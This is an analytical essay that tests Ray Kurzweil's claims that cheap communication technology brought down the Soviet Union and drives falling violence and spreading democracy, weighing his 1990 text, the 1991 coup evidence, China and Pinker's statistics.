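# Ray Kurzweil on technology, decentralization, democracy and declining violence

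## Kurzweil's argument and how his account of it changed

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has argued since 1990 that cheap communication technology works against authoritarian governments, which restrict opposition and speech and cannot be voted out in free elections. He is referring to decentralized technologies (copiers, fax machines, e-mail and the internet), which let people exchange information directly, without passing it through a point the state controls. His usual example is the Soviet Union, whose collapse in 1991 he says he predicted. More recently he has combined this argument with figures on falling violence in a wider case that information technology improves human life.

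Kurzweil came to politics from engineering. At his 2005 talk *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute in New York, the host credited him with the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, the first music synthesizer able to recreate a grand piano, and the first large-vocabulary speech recognition system on the market. The publisher's biography in his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) lists him as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary at Google. He began charting technology trends around 1980 to time his own products, and the charts led him to what he calls the law of accelerating returns.

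Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), an essay grading his own forecasts, defines the law as predictable exponential growth in the price-performance and capacity of information technologies. Price-performance is roughly how much computing or communication a dollar buys. The growth continues because engineers use the latest tools to build the next ones. When one approach reaches its limit, researchers have a strong reason to find a successor. Vacuum tubes reached their limit in the 1950s, and transistors and then integrated circuits continued the exponential growth. Kurzweil limits the law to information technologies and gives the number of blades on a razor as an example of something it does not cover.

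Kurzweil's political argument depends on exponential growth quickly turning a small network into a worldwide one. In the mid-1980s only a few thousand scientists used the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, but the network was doubling every year. At that rate it would grow 1,024-fold in a decade, so 10,000 users would become about 10 million. Kurzweil told his New York audience that he had used this growth rate to project a worldwide network for the mid-1990s.

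The growth curve of computing does not by itself imply anything about governments. Kurzweil says nobody can predict when peace will come to the Middle East, and he lists the Soviet collapse among the upheavals that did not disturb the growth of computing. To argue that cheap networks weaken dictatorships, he needs further premises about economies and states, which he supplied in his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990).

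### The argument of 1990

The political passage runs over pages 445 to 447 of the book, and Kurzweil reprinted it in 2010. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. Wealth and power increasingly depend on innovation and skill. Geography, natural resources and manual labor, the foundations of power in the First Industrial Revolution, are losing their importance.
2. Governments can force people to do manual labor, though at some cost in productivity. They cannot force people to be creative. Innovation needs a free exchange of ideas and free access to the world's accumulated knowledge.
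3. Personal computers, shared databases and electronic bulletin boards spread information far more powerfully than copiers do. A state that restricts copiers for fear of uncontrolled knowledge has more to fear from computers.
4. Engineers and other professionals need those same computers if the economy is to keep up.
5. A controlled society therefore has two courses. It can hand out the computers and open "the floodgates to free communication", or it can withhold them and become "an ineffectual third-rate power".

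Writers on technology and politics usually call this choice the dictator's dilemma. Kurzweil leaves the fourth step mostly implicit, but much of the argument depends on it, because the state faces the dilemma only if the same machine serves both purposes. A state could get the economic benefit at a tolerable political risk if it could give its engineers workstations that ran design software but could not send a banned essay to a colleague, or if it could limit open access to a few thousand trusted specialists. Kurzweil does not consider either arrangement in the passage.

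Kurzweil thought the Soviet Union was already in trouble. He wrote that Russia was economically on a level with many third-world countries and was a superpower only militarily, and that it would lose that power too if it failed to develop advanced computers. On his account, buying computers without changing anything else would still leave the country behind. Innovation also required tolerance for unorthodox ideas, encouragement of risk and the freedom to share knowledge, and he thought a society run entirely by government bureaucracies could not provide these.

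Kurzweil's forecast was cautious. He called glasnost (openness) and perestroika (restructuring), the campaigns that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had begun, first steps in a long journey. He said it was "not yet clear" whether these societies could move their entrenched bureaucracies, and he was confident only that "the pressures for such change will not go away".

Kurzweil's premises concern a government's loss of its monopoly on information, which falls short of predicting a collapse. A government can lose that monopoly and stay in power. To predict the end of Communist rule, he would have needed to argue that citizens with better information would organize against the government, and that the government would not or could not stop them by force. Predicting the breakup of the Soviet Union into fifteen states would have required further argument, because a ruling party can lose office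 without the country breaking up.

### The Orwell warning

Directly after the remark about pressures, Kurzweil wrote that societies that choose to remain controlled "will also find computers to be of value". Police already relied on computers for legitimate law enforcement, and he saw no reason why computers would be less useful for any other kind of state control. The vision and networking technologies he expected in the early twenty-first century would enable a government to carry out the total surveillance of George Orwell's *1984*. He thought computers might bring a flowering of individual expression or an era of "efficient and effective totalitarian control", and that it would "all depend on who controls the technology".

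This is hard to reconcile with the dilemma a page earlier, in which the state either admits computers and loses control of information or bans them and declines. Here the state can also admit computers and use them to watch people. The numbered steps don't rule this out, because they cover only what citizens can do with the machines, not what the police can do with them.

Kurzweil's answer is an economic argument, which he calls a "hopeful note". He says the nature of wealth and power in the new age will encourage the open society, because oppressive societies will find it hard to provide the incentives needed to pay for computers and develop them. This hope rests on the second premise, that innovation needs freedom. If that is true of whole economies, a police state will be too poor or too backward to build the Orwellian apparatus. If a state can grow rich and technically capable while remaining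 authoritarian, or can buy what freer countries invent, the argument does not answer the warning. Kurzweil's own law also weakens the argument, because it predicts that computers will keep getting cheaper, so a poor government can afford more surveillance every year.

### What the retellings added

Kurzweil has told the story of this forecast many times since. Three versions show how his account changed: remarks that the journal *Partisan Review* printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), his 2005 talk to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the overview at the start of his 2010 essay.

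| Version | What the Soviet authorities would do | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| The 1990 passage | Either provide computers or withhold them | Free communication, or decline to "third-rate power" |
| *Information Technology Symposium* | "a bit of both" | "the fall of the Soviet Union" |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | "a little bit of both" | The Soviet Union "would be destroyed" |
| Kurzweil, 2010 overview | No choice mentioned | A wave of democratization "sweeping away the Soviet Union" |

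The phrase "a bit of both" does not occur in the 1990 passage, and it changes the argument. A dilemma leaves open which option a government will choose. Kurzweil now adds that the authorities would partly admit the technology and partly ban it, and that "both would do them in", so he predicts ruin whichever way they lean. This is arguably a better hypothesis than the original, because real governments do compromise. But it needs the extra assumption that no middle course would let a government survive both the loss of control and the loss of growth. The later versions assert this without arguing for it.

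Kurzweil also changed his explanation of the cause. In 1990 he mainly cited economic pressure, arguing that the state must loosen its grip or fall behind. By 2005 he was calling decentralized technology "deeply democratizing" in itself and crediting it with fueling the whole movement toward democracy in the 1990s. He also cited new evidence from the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, when, by his account, fax machines and early e-mail kept people informed after the plotters had seized central television and radio. He said Gorbachev had agreed with this theory over lunch, but undercut the endorsement by joking that Gorbachev would have agreed with anything that put down his rival Boris Yeltsin. The coup may be good evidence that networks matter, but it happened after Kurzweil's book came out, so it cannot show what he predicted in it.

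Kurzweil's later accounts left out the warning. In the 2005 answer he mentioned censorship of blogs in China, which he said he did not support, but he described it as dealing with narrow issues and still called the technology a democratizing force. The 2010 overview does not mention Orwell, although the full passage appears some 120 pages later in the same document.

Kurzweil's reading of himself has some merit, but the 1990 passage does not predict the fall of the Soviet Union if it is read as strictly as he reads his technical forecasts. He wrote, while the Soviet Union was still a superpower, that both of its options were bad, and he expected its military standing to erode if it stagnated. Someone summarizing that from memory on a stage might well say that he saw the end coming. Elsewhere in the 2010 essay, however, he defends his technical forecasts by their exact wording. When a critic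 marked as false his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye, Kurzweil replied that he had never said all displays would work this way, or even that such displays would be common. He scores a forecast about computerized patient records as correct on the same ground. The 1990 passage is also the only one on the Soviet Union in the part of the essay that deals with the 1990 book, where a more explicit forecast from another page, had he made one, would have supported his case much better.

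He gives most of his predictions from a later book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a grade such as "correct" or "partially correct". The 1990 excerpts have no grades, and the overview lists the Soviet forecast among "examples of accurate predictions". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a critical look at his record, called scoring his prophecies "a difficult and contentious exercise". It is only mildly difficult in this case, because the original text is short and Kurzweil has published it himself.

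In the 2010 essay, Kurzweil also gives two dates for when he wrote the book, the mid-1980s on one page and the late 1980s on another. He cannot have written the published version of the passage as early as the mid-1980s, because he discusses glasnost and perestroika in it as campaigns already under way. He also says that "the forces of reaction in China" have taken a major step backward, which most likely refers to the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. If so, he finished these pages about two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, when Communist rule in Eastern Europe was already giving way. He may well have drafted the core of the argument earlier.

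### Who else was saying it

The date also matters because the idea was already widely known in Washington by 1989. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, had laid out nearly all of it in Paris in 1986, in his address *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*. He began by claiming that innovation depends on individual freedom. He said that leaders of closed societies feared information technology would undermine their control over what people read and watch, and that most of them already kept mimeograph machines and photocopiers "under lock and key". They were equally afraid that they could not compete in developing the new machines. They therefore faced "an agonizing choice" between opening their societies to the freedoms that technical progress requires and falling even farther behind the West. Shultz added that in reality they might not have a choice. Kurzweil describes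 the same dilemma and also mentions copiers.

Others followed before Kurzweil's book appeared. *Marxism*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times in October 1987, argued that new means of communication were breaking down the censorship of centralized states and would widen the gap between societies that adapted and those that did not. The following year, President Ronald Reagan spoke at Moscow State University. According to *Reagan to Soviets*, the Los Angeles Times' report of the speech, he warned that no nation could thrive in the emerging world of high technology without a high degree of personal freedom. Reagan also made a point close to Kurzweil's first premise, that human invention was making physical resources obsolete, and gave the example of one satellite replacing thousands of tons of copper wire (*Address at Moscow State University*, 1988).

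Reagan went further after leaving office. According to the catalogue entry for *Ronald Reagan speech at Guildhall in London* (1989), he said in a lecture on 13 June 1989 that the communications revolution had unleashed an irrepressible march toward democracy in the Communist world and was bringing the collapse of totalitarianism nearer. That forecast is bolder than anything in Kurzweil's passage.

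Kurzweil's associates also made the argument. Aaron Kleiner, his longtime business partner, published a column in February 1990 that is now on their company's website. In *Technology, The Entrepreneur and Perestroika*, Kleiner (1990) observed that everyone seemed to be taking credit for events in Eastern Europe, then gave some of the credit to entrepreneurs in information technology. He wrote that the Soviets had to accept the technology and the freedom it required or resign themselves to underdevelopment, and that Gorbachev had seen the inevitable and acted ahead of it.

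This does not show that Kurzweil borrowed the idea, since people who thought about computers and the Soviet economy in the 1980s could easily have arrived at it separately. But the dilemma cannot count as his discovery, or as a special success of the law of accelerating returns, because Shultz and Reagan reached it without that law. Shultz did expect computers to be 1,000 times more powerful in two decades, or to double in power about every two years, but he did not need a general theory of technological evolution to predict this.

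Kurzweil was more original about the danger. Shultz had called information "intrinsically neutral" and warned free countries not to underestimate those who would use new technologies for "repressive purposes", but his example was airline hijackers exploiting television coverage. Kurzweil identified the state as the likely abuser, named machine vision and networks as its tools, and expected the danger in the early twenty-first century.

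## Whether communication technology brought down the Soviet Union

Kurzweil says that he forecast the Soviet Union's collapse and that decentralized communication technology caused it. Either claim could be true without the other, since he could have predicted the collapse for the wrong reason or identified a real cause without foreseeing how much damage it would do.

### Scoring the forecast

Scoring a political forecast fairly requires a deadline, an outcome that an observer could recognize, and knowledge of what an informed person without the forecaster's theory would have expected at the time. Kurzweil's 1990 passage has no deadline, and neither of the outcomes in it is the end of the Soviet state.

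The publication date affects how much foresight he needed. Kurzweil says in *Information Technology Symposium* that the book came out in 1989, while IEEE Spectrum gives 1990. During those two years, Communist parties lost power across most of Eastern Europe and Lithuania declared its independence from Moscow. Kurzweil told his New York audience that he forecast a worldwide network in 1985, but it was much easier to expect trouble for the Soviet Union after those events than it was then. The passage should be judged by the later dates because of the events it mentions.

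If Kurzweil's Soviet passage means only that pressure for openness would continue, it was already true on the day of publication, and he did not write that the state would fall. John Rennie made a similar criticism in the IEEE Spectrum article about Kurzweil's 2005 forecast that computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie pointed out that if smartphones and other small devices count as disappearance, computers had already disappeared when Kurzweil made the forecast. For the Soviet passage, "partially correct" on Kurzweil's own grading scale seems about right, since he saw that the Soviet position was weak and that reform might not rescue it.

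### What the plotters seized in August 1991

Kurzweil's main evidence for the mechanism is the failed coup against Gorbachev, which he says faxes and e-mail defeated. He said in the 2000 symposium that Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, had not defeated the coup by "standing on a tank".

The coup was an attempt to stop a breakup already under way. On 20 August, Gorbachev was due to sign a new Union Treaty that would have moved power from Moscow to the republics. According to the National Security Archive (2011), the plotters acted the day before to stop the signing. They were senior officials who called themselves the Emergency Committee. *The 1991 Soviet Internet Helped Stop a Coup* (Soldatov and Borogan, 2016) identifies the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, as the real organizer. KGB forces went to Crimea, where Gorbachev was on holiday, and cut his telephone lines. At about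 seven in the morning on 19 August, tanks began moving into Moscow.

The committee moved first to control the mass media. In *Televorot*, a study of television during the coup, Bonnell and Freidin (1993) describe how the head of state broadcasting telephoned the first deputy director of TASS, the state news agency, at one in the morning and asked him to come to Communist Party headquarters. By two o'clock the chief editor of the main television news program was awake too. At dawn paratroopers surrounded the television center. The committee let nine newspapers keep publishing, and on 20 August it banned broadcasts by the Russian republic's own stations.

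The plotters did not fully suppress their opponents or cut off communications. Yeltsin's ministers were surprised to be free, according to The Moscow Times (2019). Ordinary telephone lines worked well enough to carry faxes, e-mail and reporters' calls. Two of the banned radio stations kept broadcasting from the White House, the Russian parliament building where Yeltsin had his headquarters, and from other places.

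### Who the messages reached

The e-mail network was Relcom, a commercial service that a Moscow programmers' cooperative called Demos ran with the Kurchatov nuclear research institute. Larry Press, an American professor who exchanged messages with its staff during the coup, described it soon afterwards in *Relcom, An Appropriate Technology Network*. He counted 391 member organizations in 70 cities, most of them using ordinary personal computers and dial-up telephone lines. More than a hundred were research institutes and nearly a hundred were businesses. Joining cost 20,000 rubles.

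Yeltsin's people carried his decrees to the Demos office by hand, and the staff posted them at once. Banned newspapers and news agencies sent their reports over the network, and Relcom asked subscribers to look out of the window and write back exactly what they saw. The replies showed that there were troops only in Moscow and Leningrad. Soldatov and Borogan counted 46,000 "news units" over the three days. That is impressive for a small network, and no broadcaster could have gathered the reports from the provinces so quickly.

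Relcom also survived partly because nobody tried to close it. Demos was within a mile of KGB headquarters, and Press thought the KGB could have stopped the network early on by unplugging one computer. Within days the staff had prepared backup accounts abroad and hidden locations, which would have made the network harder to stop. Polina Antonov, one of the staff, told Press during the coup that the plotters did not think of Relcom as mass media. Afterwards she and her colleagues suspected the KGB had held back because it was unsure who would win. Either way, Relcom's survival does not show that it could have withstood a determined government.

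Fax machines probably reached more offices, because they needed only a telephone line. *Catalyzing the Collapse*, a student paper by Curtis based on specialist studies of Soviet computing, reports that Yeltsin faxed his appeals to newspapers, foreign embassies and other republics. Editors of banned papers faxed whole editions for others to print. Curtis concludes that such messages helped turn the public and the military against the coup, but he has evidence only that people sent them, not of how many soldiers or protesters changed their minds because of them.

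Foreign radio had a much larger audience than e-mail. The Hoover Institution's *August 1991* (2007) describes how two reporters for Radio Liberty, which the US Congress funds, telephoned accounts from the besieged White House to Munich, and the station broadcast them back on shortwave. In a survey of 1,000 Muscovites three weeks later, 39 percent said they had heard foreign radio during the crisis, and 30 percent named Radio Liberty. The figures for Radio Liberty's Russian service ranged from 17 percent in Tallinn to 38 percent in Riga (Hoover Institution 2007). Radio Liberty's own research arm published these results, and people may have exaggerated their listening once the democrats had won. Even half the Moscow figure would be a far larger audience than Relcom could reach directly through its 391 organizations.

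State television had the largest audience. *Vremia*, the evening news, drew about 150 million viewers on a typical night, more than 80 percent of Soviet adults. On 19 August it carried a report by Sergei Medvedev that included footage of Yeltsin on the tank. The plotters had also held a televised press conference that day. BreakingNews.ie's *Russia marks 30th anniversary of failed coup that preceded collapse of USSR* (2021) describes them sweating and stuttering, and Bonnell and Freidin think they may not have known it was going out live. The next afternoon, a journalist on the main state channel reported Yeltsin's decrees declaring the coup illegal, according to The Moscow Times' *How I Remember the Putsch* (2018).

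Central television itself was able to show the picture of Yeltsin on the tank to a mass audience because journalists inside the seized building did not cooperate. This complicates Kurzweil's account. He plays down that picture and credits the newer machines with defeating the seizure of central television. Yeltsin also gained access to state radio. The medium-wave transmitters that covered European Russia needed passwords known to only three people in the Soviet communications ministry. Yeltsin's communications minister, Vladimir Bulgak, got the passwords from a friend, and by the morning of 21 August Yeltsin was speaking over the transmitters.

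A defender of Kurzweil could reply that a small network can supply news to larger ones. The Associated Press and CNN watched Relcom's postings, and a fax to one newspaper might reach thousands of readers, so the importance of e-mail is hard to measure by counting subscribers. But much of the effect then depended on broadcasters, whose technology is centralized. The plotters failed to isolate the country from a mixture of old and new media, and the old media had most of the audience.

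Gorbachev's agreement with Kurzweil adds little to this. The only account of it is Kurzweil's own, and his joke about Gorbachev's rivalry with Yeltsin suggests an obvious motive for Gorbachev to agree. Gorbachev's experience in Crimea points to radio instead, since he said he had followed events on Radio Liberty, the BBC and Voice of America.

### Why the troops did not attack

Information could defeat the coup only by influencing people who had weapons or people who could stand in their way. Crowds gathered at the White House, built barricades and argued with the soldiers. Some troops there went over to Yeltsin, and Euronews' *30 years since the failed August coup* (2021) reports that a thousand armed police cadets were sent to defend him. Bonnell and Freidin mostly credit two generals, Aleksandr Lebed and Pavel Grachev, with preventing an assault, and describe how the committee failed to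 persuade army and KGB officers to carry out its orders. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

Communication may well have influenced the officers. A commander who knows that an elected president is resisting, that crowds surround the building and that most cities are quiet has reasons to doubt that the plotters will win, and he can see that he might later stand trial for obeying them. But he could have learned most of this from *Vremia*, from a telephone call or from what he saw around him. The accounts of the coup used here contain no evidence that officers who were ready to attack held back because of information that came by fax or e-mail, which one would need to show that these technologies were decisive.

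### The computing gap

The economic half of Kurzweil's argument is that a state which withholds computers falls behind. The Soviet Union was certainly behind. According to Curtis, it had about 200,000 microcomputers in 1987, while the United States had 25 million, 125 times as many. He also cites an estimate by the economist I. Adirim that the underdeveloped computer industry was costing the country 10 percent of its national income by 1991.

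Fear of free communication explains part of this gap. Before Gorbachev, private citizens could not own personal computers or copiers, because officials worried that any computer with a printer could produce illegal literature. But the state promoted computers in factories and ministries. From the late 1960s the Communist Party pushed them into state enterprises, and Gorbachev made them a priority. In June 1985 he told a party conference that computing and microelectronics were "the catalysts of progress", and in March 1986 he announced a state committee to promote them.

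The campaign failed mainly because of central planning. Planners set each factory a target and tended to raise it if the factory did well, so managers hid spare capacity and hoarded supplies. A computer system that recorded both accurately threatened them. The party wanted computers to optimize production, but in the mid-1980s only 1 to 5 percent of the tasks managers ran on them were for that purpose, and most of the rest were accounting and statistics. Computer manufacturers had similar incentives, since a plant judged by the number of processors it made had no reason to make the printers its customers lacked.

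Kurzweil deserves some credit for writing in 1990 that a society run by bureaucracies could not supply the incentives for innovation. But that is a different argument from the dilemma. Lifting censorship would not have given a Soviet manager any reason to report his true capacity, though prices and competition might have. The gap was largely a symptom of the planned economy's problems, and Adirim thought the crash program to close it had made them worse.

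### Other explanations of the collapse

Accounts of the Soviet collapse usually emphasize Gorbachev's reforms, the economic crisis, nationalism in the republics, and the leadership's reluctance to use force. These causes overlapped, and communication technology had a different role in each.

The reforms came from the top. Gorbachev relaxed censorship and stopped the KGB's pursuit of independent publishers, and the revelations about Stalin's terror that followed damaged the party's authority. Press says that glasnost made Relcom possible and that earlier governments would have prohibited it. Western radio also benefited. The Hoover Institution reports that Radio Liberty's audience jumped when jamming ended in November 1988. In both cases, freer communication followed a political decision. Kurzweil could answer that Gorbachev decided to reform because he saw the country falling behind in technology,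 and the 1985 speech supports this. This is probably the best evidence for his theory. It helps explain why reform began, but not why the Soviet Union collapsed, because a government can start reforming for that reason and survive.

Computers explain less of the economic crisis. World oil prices roughly halved in 1986, which cut the state's export earnings, and the government covered growing deficits by printing money. Because it also held down shop prices, goods disappeared from the shelves. Better computing might have made Soviet industry more productive over the years, but it would not have closed the budget deficit.

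Nationalism best explains why the country broke into separate states. *Russia's Brightest Moment* (Kachurovskaya and Fishman, 2016) recounts that before the coup Gorbachev had been negotiating to give the republics more power within the Union. After the coup failed, his government had too little authority left to keep them in it. On 1 December more than 90 percent of voters in Ukraine backed independence, and a week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the Union dissolved. News of one republic's defiance did encourage others, but it could spread without computers. Bonnell and Freidin mention a man who led barricade-building in Leningrad during the coup and had learned how in Vilnius, where he had gone in person to help guard the Lithuanian parliament.

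Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but Gorbachev did not do so when Communist governments fell in 1989. Soviet troops did kill civilians in Vilnius in January 1991, but Moscow then stopped short of a wider crackdown. Communication technology's most plausible role was in discouraging such force, because governments find it harder to order killings, and officers to carry them out, when the news will spread at once. Still, publicity deters only leaders who care about the consequences. The Chinese government sent troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 even though the world's press was there.

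Together, these explanations imply that communication technology was a contributing cause of the Soviet collapse. It made the reforms harder to reverse and helped Yeltsin's side coordinate for three days in August. Without it, the Soviet Union would still have had an empty treasury and republics that wanted to leave.

### China and the choice that was not forced

China is the obvious test of Kurzweil's claim that a controlled society must either lose control of information or fall behind. The Communist Party stayed in power after 1989 and adopted the technology that Kurzweil thought would undermine it. China now has more than a billion internet users and the world's second-largest economy, but it is still a one-party state that censors what those users can read.

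Kurzweil himself provided some of the evidence in his 2005 talk. He said that the number of engineers graduating each year in China had risen from about 15,000 to 300,000, while the American figure had fallen from 60,000 to 53,000 over about fifteen years, and that the Chinese were now filing many patents. In his next answer he retold the story of the Soviet dilemma without asking how China had managed this while censoring its citizens.

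One possible defense of Kurzweil's theory is that China's reckoning is still to come, but without a date, no amount of Chinese success could count against the theory. Another is that China partly met his conditions by allowing private business, foreign investment and a wide exchange of technical knowledge. That seems correct, and it shows where the 1990 argument went wrong. Kurzweil treated market incentives, scientific exchange and political freedom as a single package, but China adopted the first two while withholding most of the third.

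Economic theory also gives reason to doubt that better information must weaken a dictatorship. *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes* (Edmond, 2007) models citizens who are unsure how hard their government would be to overthrow, and a government that can pay for propaganda to make it look harder. The citizens are rational and know that they are being manipulated, but they may misjudge by how much. In the model, once the underlying information becomes good enough, the government is more likely to survive. This is a mathematical result and not a finding about China, but it shows that Kurzweil's conclusion does not follow from better information alone.

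The example of one country cannot settle why the Soviet Union fell and China did not. About half the Soviet population was not Russian, and many of them lived in republics with their own governments and a legal right to secede, while more than nine in ten Chinese citizens are Han. China had begun freeing its economy a decade before it faced mass protests, and its leaders were willing to shoot protesters. These differences explain the two outcomes better than access to computers does, since China had far more computers than the Soviet Union ever did.

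## Falling violence, spreading democracy and Kurzweil's use of Pinker

In his later case for information technology, Kurzweil argues that better communication has made the world freer and less violent over several centuries, which would make the events of 1991 in the Soviet Union one episode in a long trend. His evidence on violence comes from Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that people today are far less likely to die violently than their ancestors were.

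### What Kurzweil takes from Pinker

In 2017 Kurzweil returned to the Council on Foreign Relations for a conversation published as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. He said that this was the most peaceful time in human history and that Pinker had documented an "exponential decline in the likelihood of your being killed" by other people or by states. When a Senate staff member asked him about war machines, he answered that more communication had "fostered democracy and peace", starting with books in the Middle Ages. He said the world had only one democracy two centuries earlier and a handful a century earlier.

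The count of democracies depends on the definition. Only a handful of countries, including New Zealand and Norway, let women vote in national elections in 1916, so the remark is about right if democracy requires women's suffrage. If competitive elections among men are enough, France, Switzerland, Canada and the United States also qualify, which brings the total to more than five. The number has grown enormously on either definition.

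Kurzweil says people do not notice the improvement because our information about what is wrong with the world is getting exponentially better, and because evolution has left us more attentive to bad news than to good. This is plausible, and it slightly helps his case on violence. If past killings went unrecorded more often than present ones, violence has fallen more steeply than the records show.

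*The Singularity Is Nearer* covers the subject in a chapter called "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better". In the introduction, Kurzweil says he will show that many measures of well-being are improving exponentially, and he attributes this to the law of accelerating returns. The Live Forever Club, a longevity website, lists 101 key points from the book in a piece of the same title. The list says that prosperity and declining violence reinforce each other, that information technology has "a long track record of making societies more democratic", and that, by Pinker's estimate, violent deaths overall have fallen by a factor of around five hundred since prehistoric times.

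### What drives the decline

In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his short summary of the book, Kurzweil says civilization progresses through "tightly interconnected feedback loops". Wealth pays for better education and better doctors, and healthier people create more wealth. The summary does not mention democracy or peace, but adding the book's claims about them gives a larger loop, in which cheap information makes people literate and productive, literate people demand a say in government, and richer people have more to lose by fighting. Peace then leaves more money for schools and research, which make information even cheaper.

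Several of these links have support. Weede, in *The Diffusion of Prosperity and Peace by Globalization*, reviews quantitative studies and finds a good deal of evidence that free trade leads to prosperity and democracy, and through them to the avoidance of military conflict. This is close to the second half of Kurzweil's loop, but Weede's chain begins with open markets, which a country can have without much information technology, as nineteenth-century Britain did.

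Pinker himself lists different causes, mainly a state with a monopoly on force, commerce, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy for strangers, and the use of reason. He explains how they work with a game he calls the Pacifist's Dilemma. Suppose each of two neighbors gains 5 from peace and 10 from attacking the other while he is unprepared. Each does better by attacking, and each also arms because he fears being attacked. If a government fines the attacker 15, the attack is worth minus 5 and peace becomes the better choice. Trade can have the same effect by raising the value of peace above 10. People can become less violent in this way without becoming nicer, which is why Pinker, in *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature*, says the decline is compatible with a hardheaded view of human nature.

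Pinker gives information technology some credit, since books and newspapers can widen sympathy and spread arguments, but he treats it as one influence among several. He also counts affluence among the forces that have no consistent effect on violence. Kurzweil argues that technology drives the whole process. According to a Cato Institute review of the 2024 book, he considers the law of accelerating returns directly responsible for improvements in nearly every aspect of life, including the halving of extreme poverty between 1998 and 2018. Pinker's data cannot support that claim, because they show that violence fell but not why.

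Pinker also writes that a genuine cause of the decline must be an independent development that came before it, a test Kurzweil's loop has trouble meeting. Peace and prosperity cannot explain each other's beginnings, so in Kurzweil's version the independent cause has to be information technology. But most of the fall in European homicide happened before the telegraph, when the only new information technology was print. Kurzweil does count print as information technology, and literacy may well have helped. But printing also spread the quarrels of the Reformation, which led to more than a century of religious war, and in 1994 a radio station in Rwanda urged its listeners to kill their neighbors.

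Technology also makes weapons better. The economist Lagerloef built a growth model in which technological progress makes food and other resources less scarce, so people have less reason to fight, but makes any war that does break out deadlier. In the model, an economy can go through a period of mass killing before it becomes peaceful and prosperous. Kurzweil partly agrees. He told the Council that the power of technology had worsened the Second World War, which he said killed 50 million people. If both effects are real, technological progress can either increase or reduce violence for a long time.

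### What the figures count

Pinker reports violence as a rate, usually deaths per 100,000 people per year. A village of 1,000 people with 5 killings a year has a rate of 500, while a country of 10 million with 1,000 killings a year has a rate of 10. The country has 200 times as many victims, but each inhabitant is 50 times less likely to be killed. Kurzweil asks about one person's chance of being killed, which the rate measures. The twentieth century looks much worse when measured by the total number of killings in the world.

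The figures below come from Pinker's *Nature* article *Taming the devil within us*, a talk he gave at Google, and the Breakthrough Institute's *The Long Peace*, which reports another of his talks.

| Population | Deaths per 100,000 a year | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state societies, average | 524 | War deaths |
| Germany, 20th century | 144 | War deaths |
| World, 20th century | 60 | War, genocide, man-made famine and indirect deaths |
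| World, 2005 | 0.3 | Battle deaths only |
| Europe, 14th century | 40 | Homicide |
| Europe, end of the 20th century | 1.3 | Homicide |

The two figures for the world are not comparable. The figure of 60 averages deaths from war, famine and genocide over a century that includes both world wars, while 0.3 covers soldiers and civilians killed in fighting in a single quiet year. Dividing one by the other gives a 200-fold fall, partly because they count different kinds of deaths. The figure for non-state societies has a different weakness, since it depends on the few peoples anthropologists have studied, and scholars still argue over whether those peoples resemble our distant ancestors.

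The factor of five hundred has a similar problem. It comes from dividing 524 deaths per 100,000 by a modern rate of about 1, which is roughly right for war deaths or for homicide in Western Europe but too low for violent deaths overall. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that there were 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. Using that rate, the fall from 524 is about 90-fold. A 500-fold fall would require a prehistoric rate of 2,900 per 100,000, with violence killing nearly 3 percent of the population every year. A 90-fold fall would still be an extraordinary improvement, so using the smaller number would barely weaken Kurzweil's argument.

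### Whether the decline is exponential

A quantity falls exponentially if it shrinks by the same proportion in each equal period. European homicide fell about 30-fold in roughly 650 years, an average halving time of about 130 years. That average uses only the two end points, and the fall was not steady. Pinker titles part of his book "Decivilization in the 1960s", and the American murder rate roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980. Over many centuries, however, the decline in homicide looks roughly exponential. In his 2011 class *A History of Violence*, Pinker plotted the English figures on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential decline is a straight line.

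According to Lagerloef, the number of people killed each year in war and genocide rose until the middle of the twentieth century and has since declined. Pinker notes that the first decade of this century had far fewer war deaths than any of the five decades before it. But an exponential curve doesn't fit the whole period, because it would miss both world wars.

Even where "exponential" fits the decline in violence, it means something different than it does for computing. Kurzweil says the price-performance of computing doubles about every sixteen months. European homicide took roughly a hundred times as long to halve. Exponential growth also gets steeper, while exponential decline flattens as it approaches zero, so each later reduction is smaller. The futurist Mike Treder missed this in 2007 when he suggested that Pinker's falling curve might soon become nearly vertical and reach a singularity.

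In 2017, Kurzweil conflated the trend in computing with the trends in violence and democracy. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *Wired*, asked whether the recent troubles of American democracy were a blip in a continuing trend. Kurzweil replied that the Second World War had been "a pretty big blip" and had not affected these trends at all. He was referring to the price-performance of computing, which kept improving through the war. But the rate of violent death rose during the war, and the number of democracies fell as Germany conquered much of Europe. Steady progress in computing therefore gives no assurance that violence will keep falling or that democracy will keep spreading.

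### Whether the peace since 1945 proves a trend

The great powers have not fought a world war for more than 80 years, but that is weak evidence that the danger has fallen, because most of the danger comes from rare, enormous wars. War sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few of the largest wars account for much of the total death toll. Most wars kill thousands of people, but the two world wars killed tens of millions.

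Suppose world wars occur at random, once a century on average, and that this rate has not changed since 1945. The probability of 80 years without one is then e^(−0.8), or about 45 percent, so the long quiet would be unsurprising even if the world were no safer. If the rate had halved to one every two centuries, the probability would be e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent. Eighty years without a world war therefore favor the lower rate by only about 1.5 to 1. If the old rate was one every 50 years, as the twentieth century might suggest, the chance of 80 years without one falls to 20 percent, which is suggestive but well above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

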